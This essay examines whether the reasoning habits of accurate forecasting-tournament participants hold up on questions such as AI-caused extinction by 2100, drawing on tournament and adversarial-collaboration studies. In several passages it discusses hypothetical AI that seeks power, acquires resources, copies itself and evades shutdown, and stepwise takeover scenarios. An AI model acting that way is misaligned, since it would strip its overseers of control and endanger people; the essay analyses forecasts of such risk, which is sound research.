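# Do the reasoning habits that win forecasting tournaments mislead on unprecedented long-run risks?

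## How forecasters' reasoning is scored and which habits predict accuracy

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score each person once they know what happened. Tournaments since 2011 have shown that some people are reliably better than others at predicting world events. Researchers have also studied the forecasters' written explanations, called rationales, to find out how they reason. Accurate forecasters tend to look up how often similar things have happened before and to weigh opposing considerations. Many observers say that accurate forecasters also start from the status quo, change their probabilities in small steps and distrust new stories about cause and effect, though there is less evidence for those habits.

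Almost all of this evidence comes from questions whose outcomes became known within about a year. Researchers have since asked the same forecasters questions such as whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100. Nothing of that kind has ever happened, and nobody can score the forecasts in time to learn from them. People disagree about whether the forecasters' habits help, make no difference or do harm on such questions, and the answer affects how much anyone should trust a low estimate of the risk.

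### Tournaments, scores and a missile question

The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, funded five university-based teams to predict hundreds of political, economic and military events. The questions typically resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the win to training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, algorithms that combined individual forecasts, and the grouping of the best forecasters into elite teams. These superforecasters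 were the most accurate 2% in each year. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, reports in its review of the project that about 70% of them kept the title from one year to the next. Luck therefore cannot account for most of their success.

A later IARPA tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September 2019. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues compare two of the answers. One forecaster tried to work out Kim Jong Un's motives: "When Kim feels ignored he goes to great lengths" to win attention. The other noted that the last known launch of such a missile had been in 2017.

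The Kim-watcher took the inside view, reasoning from the particulars of the case. The other forecaster took the outside view, placing the case among similar past cases and asking how often the event occurred in them. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of past cases is the reference class, which tournament researchers call the comparison class. North Korea fired several short-range missiles that summer but nothing of medium range until 2 October, two days after the window closed, so the answer was no. A single question gives very little evidence about which forecaster reasons better.

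Scoring forecasts over many questions is meant to settle that. Suppose the Kim-watcher had said 70% and the other forecaster 10% (the numbers are invented). The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With an outcome of 0, the 10% forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01 and the 70% forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. IARPA's original version added up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the scores on a yes-or-no question.

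Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 30% and 0.25 if they say 10%. More generally, if the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the error adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected score.

The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the 10% forecast scores 0.11 and the 70% forecast 1.20. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize forecasts near zero when the event happens. If a missile of the right range had gone up in September, a forecaster who had said 1% would have had a Brier score of 0.98, and one who had said 0.01% would have had almost the same score, 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores would have been 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of exactly zero would have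 received an infinite penalty, which is awkward in practice. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, point out that forecasts of 0% and 100% are not uncommon in their data, that a logarithmic score would require them to alter those forecasts first, and that it is hard to justify one way of altering them over another. They used the Brier score, as the IARPA tournaments did.

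Raw scores also flatter people who pick easy questions, so researchers usually compare each forecaster with others on the same question.

### What accurate forecasters write

The fullest study of rationales, and the source of the missile example, is *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022). It was published in a journal, and the manuscript gives the results in detail. Karvetski and colleagues used software to score the text in two sets of tournament data for various features, then checked which features were associated with accuracy.

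Their first study used a 2019 tournament with 399 questions, which stayed open for 97 days on average. Seventy per cent of the questions concerned politics and international relations. Only 15 (4%) concerned technology, such as whether Telecom Italia and Open Fiber would announce a deal and whether a nuclear or radiological accident of a certain severity would occur that summer. The forecasters were paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They worked alone but could read one another's rationales. The researchers discarded very short rationales and people with fewer than ten forecasts, which left 485 forecasters and 27,507 rationales averaging 73 words. They measured accuracy by comparing each forecast with the crowd's consensus on the same day.

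To detect comparison classes, the researchers built their own classifier. They took two rationales from each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without, and trained a model to tell them apart by the words used. The words that best separated the two groups were mostly about time and quantity, such as "year", "last", "past", "average" and "ranged". On more than 300 new rationales, the model's scores correlated at .52 with a human reader's grades. That is good enough for averages over many rationales, but the model cannot distinguish a well-chosen comparison class from a badly chosen one.

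A second program scored "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 (one-dimensional, right-or-wrong reasoning) to 7 (explicit integration of trade-offs). One rationale for a forecast about North Korean missile tests scored 1.5. The forecaster noted recent short-range launches, saw no slowdown and concluded that North Korea would probably test again. Another forecaster, whose rationale scored 4, considered the regime's cycle of sanctions and provocation, the chance that a distracted President Trump would leave Kim feeling forgotten, the 2017 tests and the danger of annoying China, and concluded that a test was possible but "not exceedingly likely". Both forecasters drew on past launches, but the first relied on short-range launches from a month earlier, while medium-range launches had stopped in 2017. The forecast therefore depended mostly on which past launches to count.

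The software distinguishes dialectical complexity, where the writer grapples with competing perspectives (more "howevers"), from elaborative complexity, where the writer gives more reasons for the same conclusion (more "moreovers"). A word-counting program called LIWC measured features such as tentative language and references to the past or future.

The second study used the Good Judgment Project's data from the first IARPA tournament, covering 481 questions and 69,263 initial forecasts. It analyzed 1,948 forecaster-years, each of which is one person's average over one year of the tournament. The correlations with accuracy were as follows.

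| Feature of the rationale | Study 1 (485 forecasters) | Study 2 (1,948 forecaster-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | .18 | .32 |
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Integrative complexity overall | .17 | .28 |
| Tentative words | .17 | .03 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Focus on the past | .13 | positive |
| Focus on the future | −.09 | negative |
| Word count | .12 | positive, but below .28 |

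Comparison classes and dialectical complexity stand out as predictors of accuracy in both studies. Accurate forecasters also write more, and longer rationales have more room for every feature, so the researchers checked whether each feature predicted accuracy better than length did. Only comparison classes and the integrative and dialectical scores were better predictors than length. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) still treats comparison classes and dialectical complexity as the strongest of the older text measures, and as a demanding benchmark for newer ones.

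These correlations are modest, though. A correlation of .20 accounts for 4% of the variation in accuracy, and one of .32 for about 10%. The larger correlations in Study 2 are probably due partly to the project's design. It trained some forecasters to use comparison classes, put some in teams, and grouped its superforecasters in teams of their own. All of these groups were more accurate and used more comparison classes than untrained individuals, so some of the .32 correlation may reflect conditions that increased both. Study 1 had no training or teams, so its correlation of .18 is the safer guide to how much using comparison classes helps by itself.

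In an experiment in the project's fourth year, some forecasters learned that the organisers would judge them on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that knowing this added about 21 words to a rationale and raised its comparison-class score as much as training or membership of a superforecaster team did. It improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.23 for superforecaster status. Forecasters can evidently make their reasoning look better on request without becoming much more accurate.

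The manuscript's tables link accuracy to more focus on the past and less on the future. One sentence in its discussion section reverses this, and the published abstract drops the manuscript abstract's claim about the past. The effects are small, and focus on the past predicted accuracy no better than word count in Study 1. The classifier for comparison classes also relies on words like "last" and "past", so the two measures overlap and should not count as separate findings.

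Zong and colleagues had found a similar pattern among users of the public website Good Judgment Open. They collected 441 yes-or-no questions and, after filtering, 55,099 forecasts with written justifications from 2,284 people. They compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The accurate group wrote more (an average of 69 words and punctuation marks, against 47), made more uncertain statements and quoted outside sources more often. They also referred more to the past and less to the present and future. After the researchers corrected for having run thirty comparisons, the differences in uncertainty, quotation and references to the present and future remained statistically significant, but the difference in references to the past did not. A language model given only the text could classify forecasters as good or bad with roughly 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for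 guessing.

*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) examined how forecasters' comments affect the people who read them. Forecasters in one system wrote comments, and forecasters in a parallel system saw them as anonymous tips, which they could use to revise their own probabilities. The researchers recorded how highly people rated each of 8,498 comments, how often readers changed a forecast after seeing it and, for about half the comments, whether the change was an improvement. Ratings correlated at .45 with how often readers changed their forecasts but at .01 with improvement, so they were practically useless for identifying which comments helped.

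The comments that did help contained more adverbs and more conjunctions such as "though", "since" and "whereas", which fits the result for dialectical complexity. Comments with more quotations, numbers and past-tense verbs convinced people without making them more accurate. Zong and colleagues found more quotations and more talk of the past among good forecasters, but they measured the accuracy of the writers, not the effect on readers. Looking up the record may well help the person who does it, while a reader gains little from being given a quotation and a date. This is discouraging for anyone trying to judge an argument about AI risk from its prose, because they are in the same position as the people who rated those comments.

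### What the training taught

The correlations so far don't show whether the habits cause accuracy or whether clever, diligent people simply have them. The Good Judgment Project's training experiment comes closest to an answer because it assigned people to training at random. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that a training module that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over a control group in each of four years.

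The later version of the module was called CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym for comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting and updating, models, post-mortems, selecting the right questions, knowing the power-players, norms of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards and black swans. A black swan is a rare, highly consequential event that past experience gave little reason to expect. The guidelines include thinking about the border between known and unknown unknowns and, under "other perspectives", looking for blind spots, with revolutions and technologies as the examples. Tournament training therefore covers surprises, although some people describe it as teaching forecasters to expect nothing to happen.

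Everyone in the trained group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which parts worked, and Chang and colleagues call for studies that would separate them. After training, forecasters could tag each explanation with the principles they had used, and they did so for 69% of explanations. AI Impacts notes that comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues later checked the fourth-year tags against the text of the explanations. Self-reported use of comparison classes correlated only .29 with what their classifier detected, and it predicted accuracy at .15, compared with .33 for the classifier's scores. The tags are therefore a poor record of what people did, and a principle like "wildcards and black swans" may have seemed useless partly because people tagged it badly. It may also have had few chances to improve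 forecasts, because most of the questions closed within a year.

The training seems to work mainly by reducing noise, though its designers expected it to work mainly by curing biases. Noise is the scatter in judgement that would make a forecaster say 20% on Monday and 45% on Thursday with no news in between. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical analysis that split the gains from training, teams and superforecaster selection into less bias, less noise and more information. More than half of the gain came from less noise. Comparison classes probably help with this, because a forecaster who begins each question from a count of past cases, even a crude one, has a steadier starting point than one who begins from the morning's headlines. But a steady starting point is useful only if it is roughly right, and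 Mellers and colleagues warn of events for which the historical base rate is "deceptively calm".

### Which habits have evidence behind them

Researchers have measured three habits in forecasters' written rationales and linked them to accuracy: using comparison classes, weighing opposing views, and focusing more on the past than the future. The evidence for the third is weaker.

Starting from the status quo does not belong in that group, although people often speak as if it did, because none of these studies scored rationales for whether the writer began by assuming that things would stay as they are. The indirect evidence is mixed. Zong and colleagues found "it seems unlikely" and "there is no" among the phrases that best marked good forecasters, and Schwartz and colleagues found negative words in the comments that helped. But "will continue to" and "will still be", which also seem to predict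 continuity, were among the phrases that marked bad forecasters.

The main reason to favor the status quo is that many questions ask whether some change will occur within a few months. An event that happens on average once every five years has about a 5% chance of happening in a 97-day window, so a forecaster who starts from "no" will usually be close. This habit is easy to confuse with the outside view. Zong and colleagues quote a forecast that gave Kim a 5% chance of visiting Seoul before October 2019, because no North Korean leader had set foot there since partition. That forecast uses a base rate and also favors the status quo, so its score can't show which habit made it accurate. Predicting that a trend will continue is different from both, and the project's training taught people to extrapolate over time when the quantity was continuous.

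Updating in small steps is better established, but researchers inferred this habit from the numbers forecasters entered, not from their written rationales. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, lists the frequency of belief updating among the predictors of accuracy, and Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that incremental updaters were more accurate. The text studies provide little further evidence, since Karvetski and colleagues analysed only the first rationale each person wrote on a question. Updating often and updating by small amounts are also separate habits. According to AI Impacts' summary, Tetlock advises making many small updates and occasionally a big one when the situation calls for it.

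The remaining habit is distrust of novel mechanisms, meaning proposed causes that nobody has yet seen produce an event of the kind in question. Its link to accuracy is mostly conjecture. The idea has some basis in Tetlock's earlier work on political experts, where the better forecasters were sceptical of grand schemes and the worse ones applied one big idea to everything. Detailed scenarios by themselves were also an unpromising way to forecast. But doubting one-idea theorists is different from doubting new causes, and none of these studies scored rationales for how they treated unprecedented causes. The studies included so few questions about technology that there would have been little to score. The training, as its last two letters show, leaned against this distrust.

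The research provides little evidence about how to tell a 3% risk from a 0.3% risk, because of two sensible choices about which questions and forecasts to include. According to AI Impacts, the organisers of the first IARPA tournament chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. In their first study, Karvetski and colleagues also excluded forecasts on yes-or-no questions made when the consensus already gave the correct answer a probability of at least 95%, because most of those came near the deadline, when the outcome was hardly in doubt.

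### Forecasts for 2100

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about whether AI would wipe out humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They first made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams over four stages, writing rationales as they went. The institute paid prizes for good rationales as well as for accuracy. Some questions would not resolve for decades, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* explains the thinking behind such designs: ordinary tournaments can track short-run events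 that might lead towards a catastrophe, but debates about the long run tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

For the extinction question, participants estimated the chance that AI would end humanity or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports median estimates of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. All of these forecasts predate the release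 of ChatGPT, since participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022.

Differing views about how soon advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour or had changed the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters who replied then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2% but still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

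Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well forecasters predict other people's answers, supports the lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088%. But superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

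Under the usual Brier scoring rule, even a long series of outcomes would be slow to show which camp was more accurate. If many independent risks each had a true chance of 3% and a forecaster said 0.38% every time, the error would add an average of 0.0007 per question to the Brier score, by the formula given earlier. Saying 10% when the true chance is 30% adds 0.04, nearly sixty times as much. The logarithmic score penalizes the second error only about four times as much as the first. A tournament scored by the Brier rule therefore gives its winners very little practice in estimating small probabilities and barely penalizes them for getting these wrong.

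People may not be able to report such numbers consistently. Ezra Karger, who led the journal paper, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among superforecasters and experts.

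The habits that tournaments reward appear in the XPT teams' written arguments. Forecasters who argued for a low probability appealed to past cases, pointing to the poor record of earlier predictions about advanced AI. They also doubted that any mechanism could kill everyone, given the logistics and the millions of people who live in remote places. Those who argued for a higher probability listed mechanisms, from engineered pathogens to AI systems that improve themselves, and noted that recent progress had outpaced forecasts.

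## The case for keeping these habits on long-run risks

Some forecasters believe they should use the same habits for a question about 2100 as for one about next summer, and perhaps apply them more strictly. They include many of the superforecasters in the XPT, the sceptics in a follow-up study, and superforecasters who reviewed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. They argue that distant questions leave more room for vivid stories and overconfidence, and that a claim about the end of humanity needs strong evidence. They also argue that a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong while people tried to stop it, and that no rival way of forecasting has a better record.

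Some of these points support the habits themselves. Others support only the low estimates that people have reached with them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the fullest record of the sceptics' reasoning. It reports an adversarial collaboration run in April and May 2023, a format in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven people on the concerned side were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

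The participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls with opponents. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

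The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In the concerned group, six participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments explain little of even this small movement.

The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the difference between 20% and 0.12% does not measure how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The sceptics' own first estimates ran from one in a billion to 3%, a thirty-million-fold range. Since the sceptics mostly shared the same training and style of reasoning, those habits don't determine the estimate on a question like this.

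### Errors that grow without feedback

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare statement, to overrate what they know and to forget how rarely similar events happen. Forecasters who make these mistakes about elections will get bad scores within a year, but they will never get scores for their forecasts about 2100. Defenders of the habits infer that the mistakes should be worse on long-run questions, which makes the habits that correct them more valuable there.

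The XPT offers some support for keeping these habits. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The researchers suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence more freely when they were less likely to get an embarrassing score.

The contrast between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence for this, because somebody who correctly expected AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would show the same pattern. The believers' misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain that way, and suggests that they spent too much time with people who agreed with them. But sceptics lack feedback too, so one who says one in a billion is no more likely to be embarrassed than a believer who says 50%.

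In the 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger explained how easily the public's estimates shift. His institute asked several hundred people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. After the institute showed the same people eight or ten rare events with known probabilities, their median answer fell to one in 30 million.

When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number on the new list. The comparisons had given them numbers to choose from but no information about AI, so the first result supports comparison with known frequencies less than it might seem to. The results do show that an ordinary respondent who answers 2% may mean little more than "unlikely". Karger notes that nobody had yet tried the exercise on superforecasters or experts.

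The lack of feedback is therefore a reason to keep these habits, including the habit of doubting one's own certainty. It gives no special support to low estimates, and it is a strong reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion forecast.

### The burden of proof

Many of the sceptics thought the case for catastrophe rested on theory with too little evidence behind it. One, called Blake in the study, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except where the theory has a solid grounding in something like mathematics. Tetlock's work on political experts gives some reason to agree. The best statement of the objection came from Stella, a member of the concerned group, when the researchers asked that group to summarise the sceptics' views. Stella wrote that the arguments for AI risk involve long chains of reasoning, vague concepts such as "intelligence" and no direct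 empirical evidence, and that arguments of this type are often wrong, which applies the outside view to arguments instead of events.

The slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence has an exact version in probability theory. A person's odds after seeing evidence equal their earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at one in 10,000 needs a multiplier of about 300 to reach 3%, while someone who starts at one in 100 needs only about three.

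The forecast therefore depends on the starting point, and the two groups disagreed about it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would suddenly end, because humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it would be surprising if humans survived alongside something much more intelligent, and pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

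Both of these appeal to past cases. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared, which is what tournament training recommends. The burden-of-proof argument supports starting from a base rate and demanding more evidence the further an estimate moves from it. It favors a low estimate only for people who have already accepted the sceptics' reference class.

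A looser version puts the burden of proof on whoever makes an alarming claim and lets everyone else ignore the claim until it is proved. That rule is reasonable in a courtroom, but a forecaster has to give a probability even for an unproved claim, and that probability could be 0.1% or 10%.

It would help to know whether people who distrust long theoretical arguments forecast better than people who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the questions it still wants to investigate.

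### How many things have to go wrong

Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over the number of steps needed for AI to cause extinction. Somebody must build extremely capable AI, it must acquire goals that conflict with human survival, people must fail to notice or fail to stop it, and it must then succeed in killing everyone. A vivid story makes it easy to overlook that every step is needed, because each new detail makes the story more convincing but less probable.

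Breaking a forecast into steps is a good habit, but it doesn't necessarily produce a low probability. Suppose there are six steps, each with a one-in-three chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.14%, close to the sceptics' median. If each step has a two-in-three chance instead, the chance of all six is 8.8%.

Carlsmith's report took the same approach. His probabilities for the period to 2070, which Hadshar reproduces, begin with a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand their situation. He then gives an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them, and a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Finally, he gives a 65% chance that some deployed systems seek power on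 a scale that causes, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. These multiply to 13.5%. His overall estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%, so the remaining steps have a combined probability of about 37%.

That figure is roughly forty times the sceptics' median, even though it comes from a method the sceptics recommend and is for an earlier date. Good Judgment's reviewers had a report that already set out its steps. This format suits the argument because a critic can say which probability is too high and why, which takes more than observing that there are many steps.

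The steps may also be correlated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that advanced AI proves very hard to control. If it does, each of the six steps has a 90% chance. Otherwise, each has a 27% chance. Each step then has a one-in-three chance overall, but the chance of all six is about 5%, nearly forty times what a forecaster would get by multiplying the one-in-three figures together. People who assign each step a modest probability can easily make this mistake, because avoiding it requires them to judge each step as if the earlier ones had really happened.

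A concerned participant called Teshi raised a different difficulty. Sceptics estimate the probability of extinction by listing the steps it requires and multiplying their probabilities. Teshi's side does the same for survival, which requires steps such as solving a hard technical problem and getting rival developers to cooperate. Either method gives a low probability to the outcome it breaks into steps, so forecasters need an independent reason to treat survival or extinction as the default.

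The sceptics' last step is their strongest. In the rationales Hadshar collects, one XPT team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand of them belong to tribes with no need of the outside world, well above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Another team compared such people to raccoons, saying an AI fighting for control of the world would have no reason to hunt them down.

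The difficulty of killing the last survivors is a good reason for a low estimate of extinction, but it has much less bearing on whether AI will be a disaster. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's figure was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. This difficulty accounts for part of the disagreement, but plainly not most of it.

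### Warnings and what people do about them

Sceptics also expect governments and companies to restrict AI systems or shut them down if they start causing harm. They argue that a hostile system would have to take over chip factories and mines while several nuclear-armed states tried to stop it. Some have compared current worries about AI to earlier alarms about technology, such as the Y2K computer bug.

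The concerned group found this somewhat persuasive. One member went from 60% to 30% during the study, partly because the public mood had shifted towards slowing down AI research. Oddly, the sceptics thought some kinds of response less likely than the concerned group did. Their median chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030 was 10%, against 80% for the concerned group, although on another question about AI regulation the sceptics gave the higher figure (50% against 36%). The two positions are consistent if governments act only when the danger is visible and the sceptics saw little danger coming by 2030.

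Much of the study was about which warnings would change people's minds. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 near-term "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift estimates of the long-run risk. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

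The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and their estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen. For a typical pair of opponents, learning whether it happened would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate after a decade in which it did not happen.

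Other events would also change the sceptics' estimates. Two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would take their median to 1.3%. Their median would go to 1% if their peers became more worried, with the median XPT superforecaster putting AI extinction at 5% or more. If three of five prominent alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median sceptic's estimate would stay the same, while the median concerned participant's would fall to 6%.

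Some of this stubbornness follows from arithmetic. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or higher.

But arithmetic doesn't explain why the estimate would stop at 1% after such a test result. A sceptic called James explained that the abilities might be barely present, that nothing would oblige the AI to harm anyone, and that the news would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. On this view, the expected response to warnings keeps the risk low both before and after a warning. That may be correct, but it is also an inside-view argument, a causal story about how institutions will behave in a situation they have never faced. Forecasters who distrust such stories ought to distrust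 this one too. Demanding demonstrations before becoming alarmed is sensible if the demonstrations come early enough to act on, but the forecasting record can't show whether they will.

### A slower danger

The two groups' forecasts for a longer period were much closer than their headline numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians were as follows.

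| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics put the total risk over a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about one outcome, a collapse in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, which they put at 4% against the concerned group's 2%.

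The sceptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, as with self-driving cars, along with slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They gave a median 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

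The sceptics' 0.12% estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast they expect change to come. They extend the tournament forecaster's preference for gradual change from a few months to several centuries, and this is where their low estimate depends most directly on that habit. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070. The concerned group gave 43%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every member of that group. If change comes faster than the sceptics expect, one of the main reasons for their low estimate for 2100 no longer holds, and a large part of the risk they assign to later centuries might belong in this one.

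Several sceptics disliked the label, incidentally. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote.

### Whose forecasts to trust

The remaining argument for these habits is that superforecasters have a scored record, while people who reason from theories about advanced AI mostly do not. A defender of the habits can fairly ask why anyone would drop a tested method for an untested one when the question becomes hardest. High stakes don't answer that objection, because they justify spending more on precautions against a small risk but have no bearing on how large the risk is.

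The weakness in this argument is that the habits have been tested only on short-run questions. Rosenberg and colleagues say of long-range technological forecasting that "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well". Some members of the concerned group also had strong public records on short-run questions, so past accuracy did not cleanly separate the two groups. The argument justifies keeping the habits until somebody shows that something else works better, but it doesn't justify confidence in the 0.12% figure.

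In a conversation with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger discussed four possible explanations for the gap. He thinks the study counts against the first, poor engagement between the two sides, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. He also saw no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have resolved the disagreement when 50 to 100 had not. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. He found more support for different expectations about the long run and for differences in worldview that go beyond AI. In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for others, as they would if some people think the world is more fragile than others do.

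He declined to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have proved themselves in what he called "regular times", but if AI is changing the world so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, the experts may be better guides. He doesn't favor splitting the difference, because the truth may lie outside the range of both groups. Selection may also have distorted both samples. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend months forecasting them.

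He advises testing any decision against both estimates. If a policy makes sense at both 0.3% and 3%, the dispute doesn't need to be settled first. If it makes sense at only one, the decision-maker should admit to being uncertain about the policy. Matt Clancy studied whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh its dangers, and his answer depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

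## The case that these habits weaken or reverse

Forecasters win tournaments with habits that suit the questions asked, and most of those questions have concerned fairly stable systems over a few months. The dangers people worry about for 2100 may come from less stable systems, in which one change sets off further and larger ones. If so, the habits that won tournaments may be useless or even make forecasts worse.

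On unprecedented risks, the link between a reasoning habit and accuracy could weaken towards zero, so that forecasters with the habit do no better than those without it. If critics show this, a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% deserves no more weight than that of any other careful person who has studied AI. The link could also reverse, so that forecasters with the habit do worse. If critics show that, they can treat a forecaster's attachment to the status quo as a sign that the true risk is higher than that forecaster thinks.

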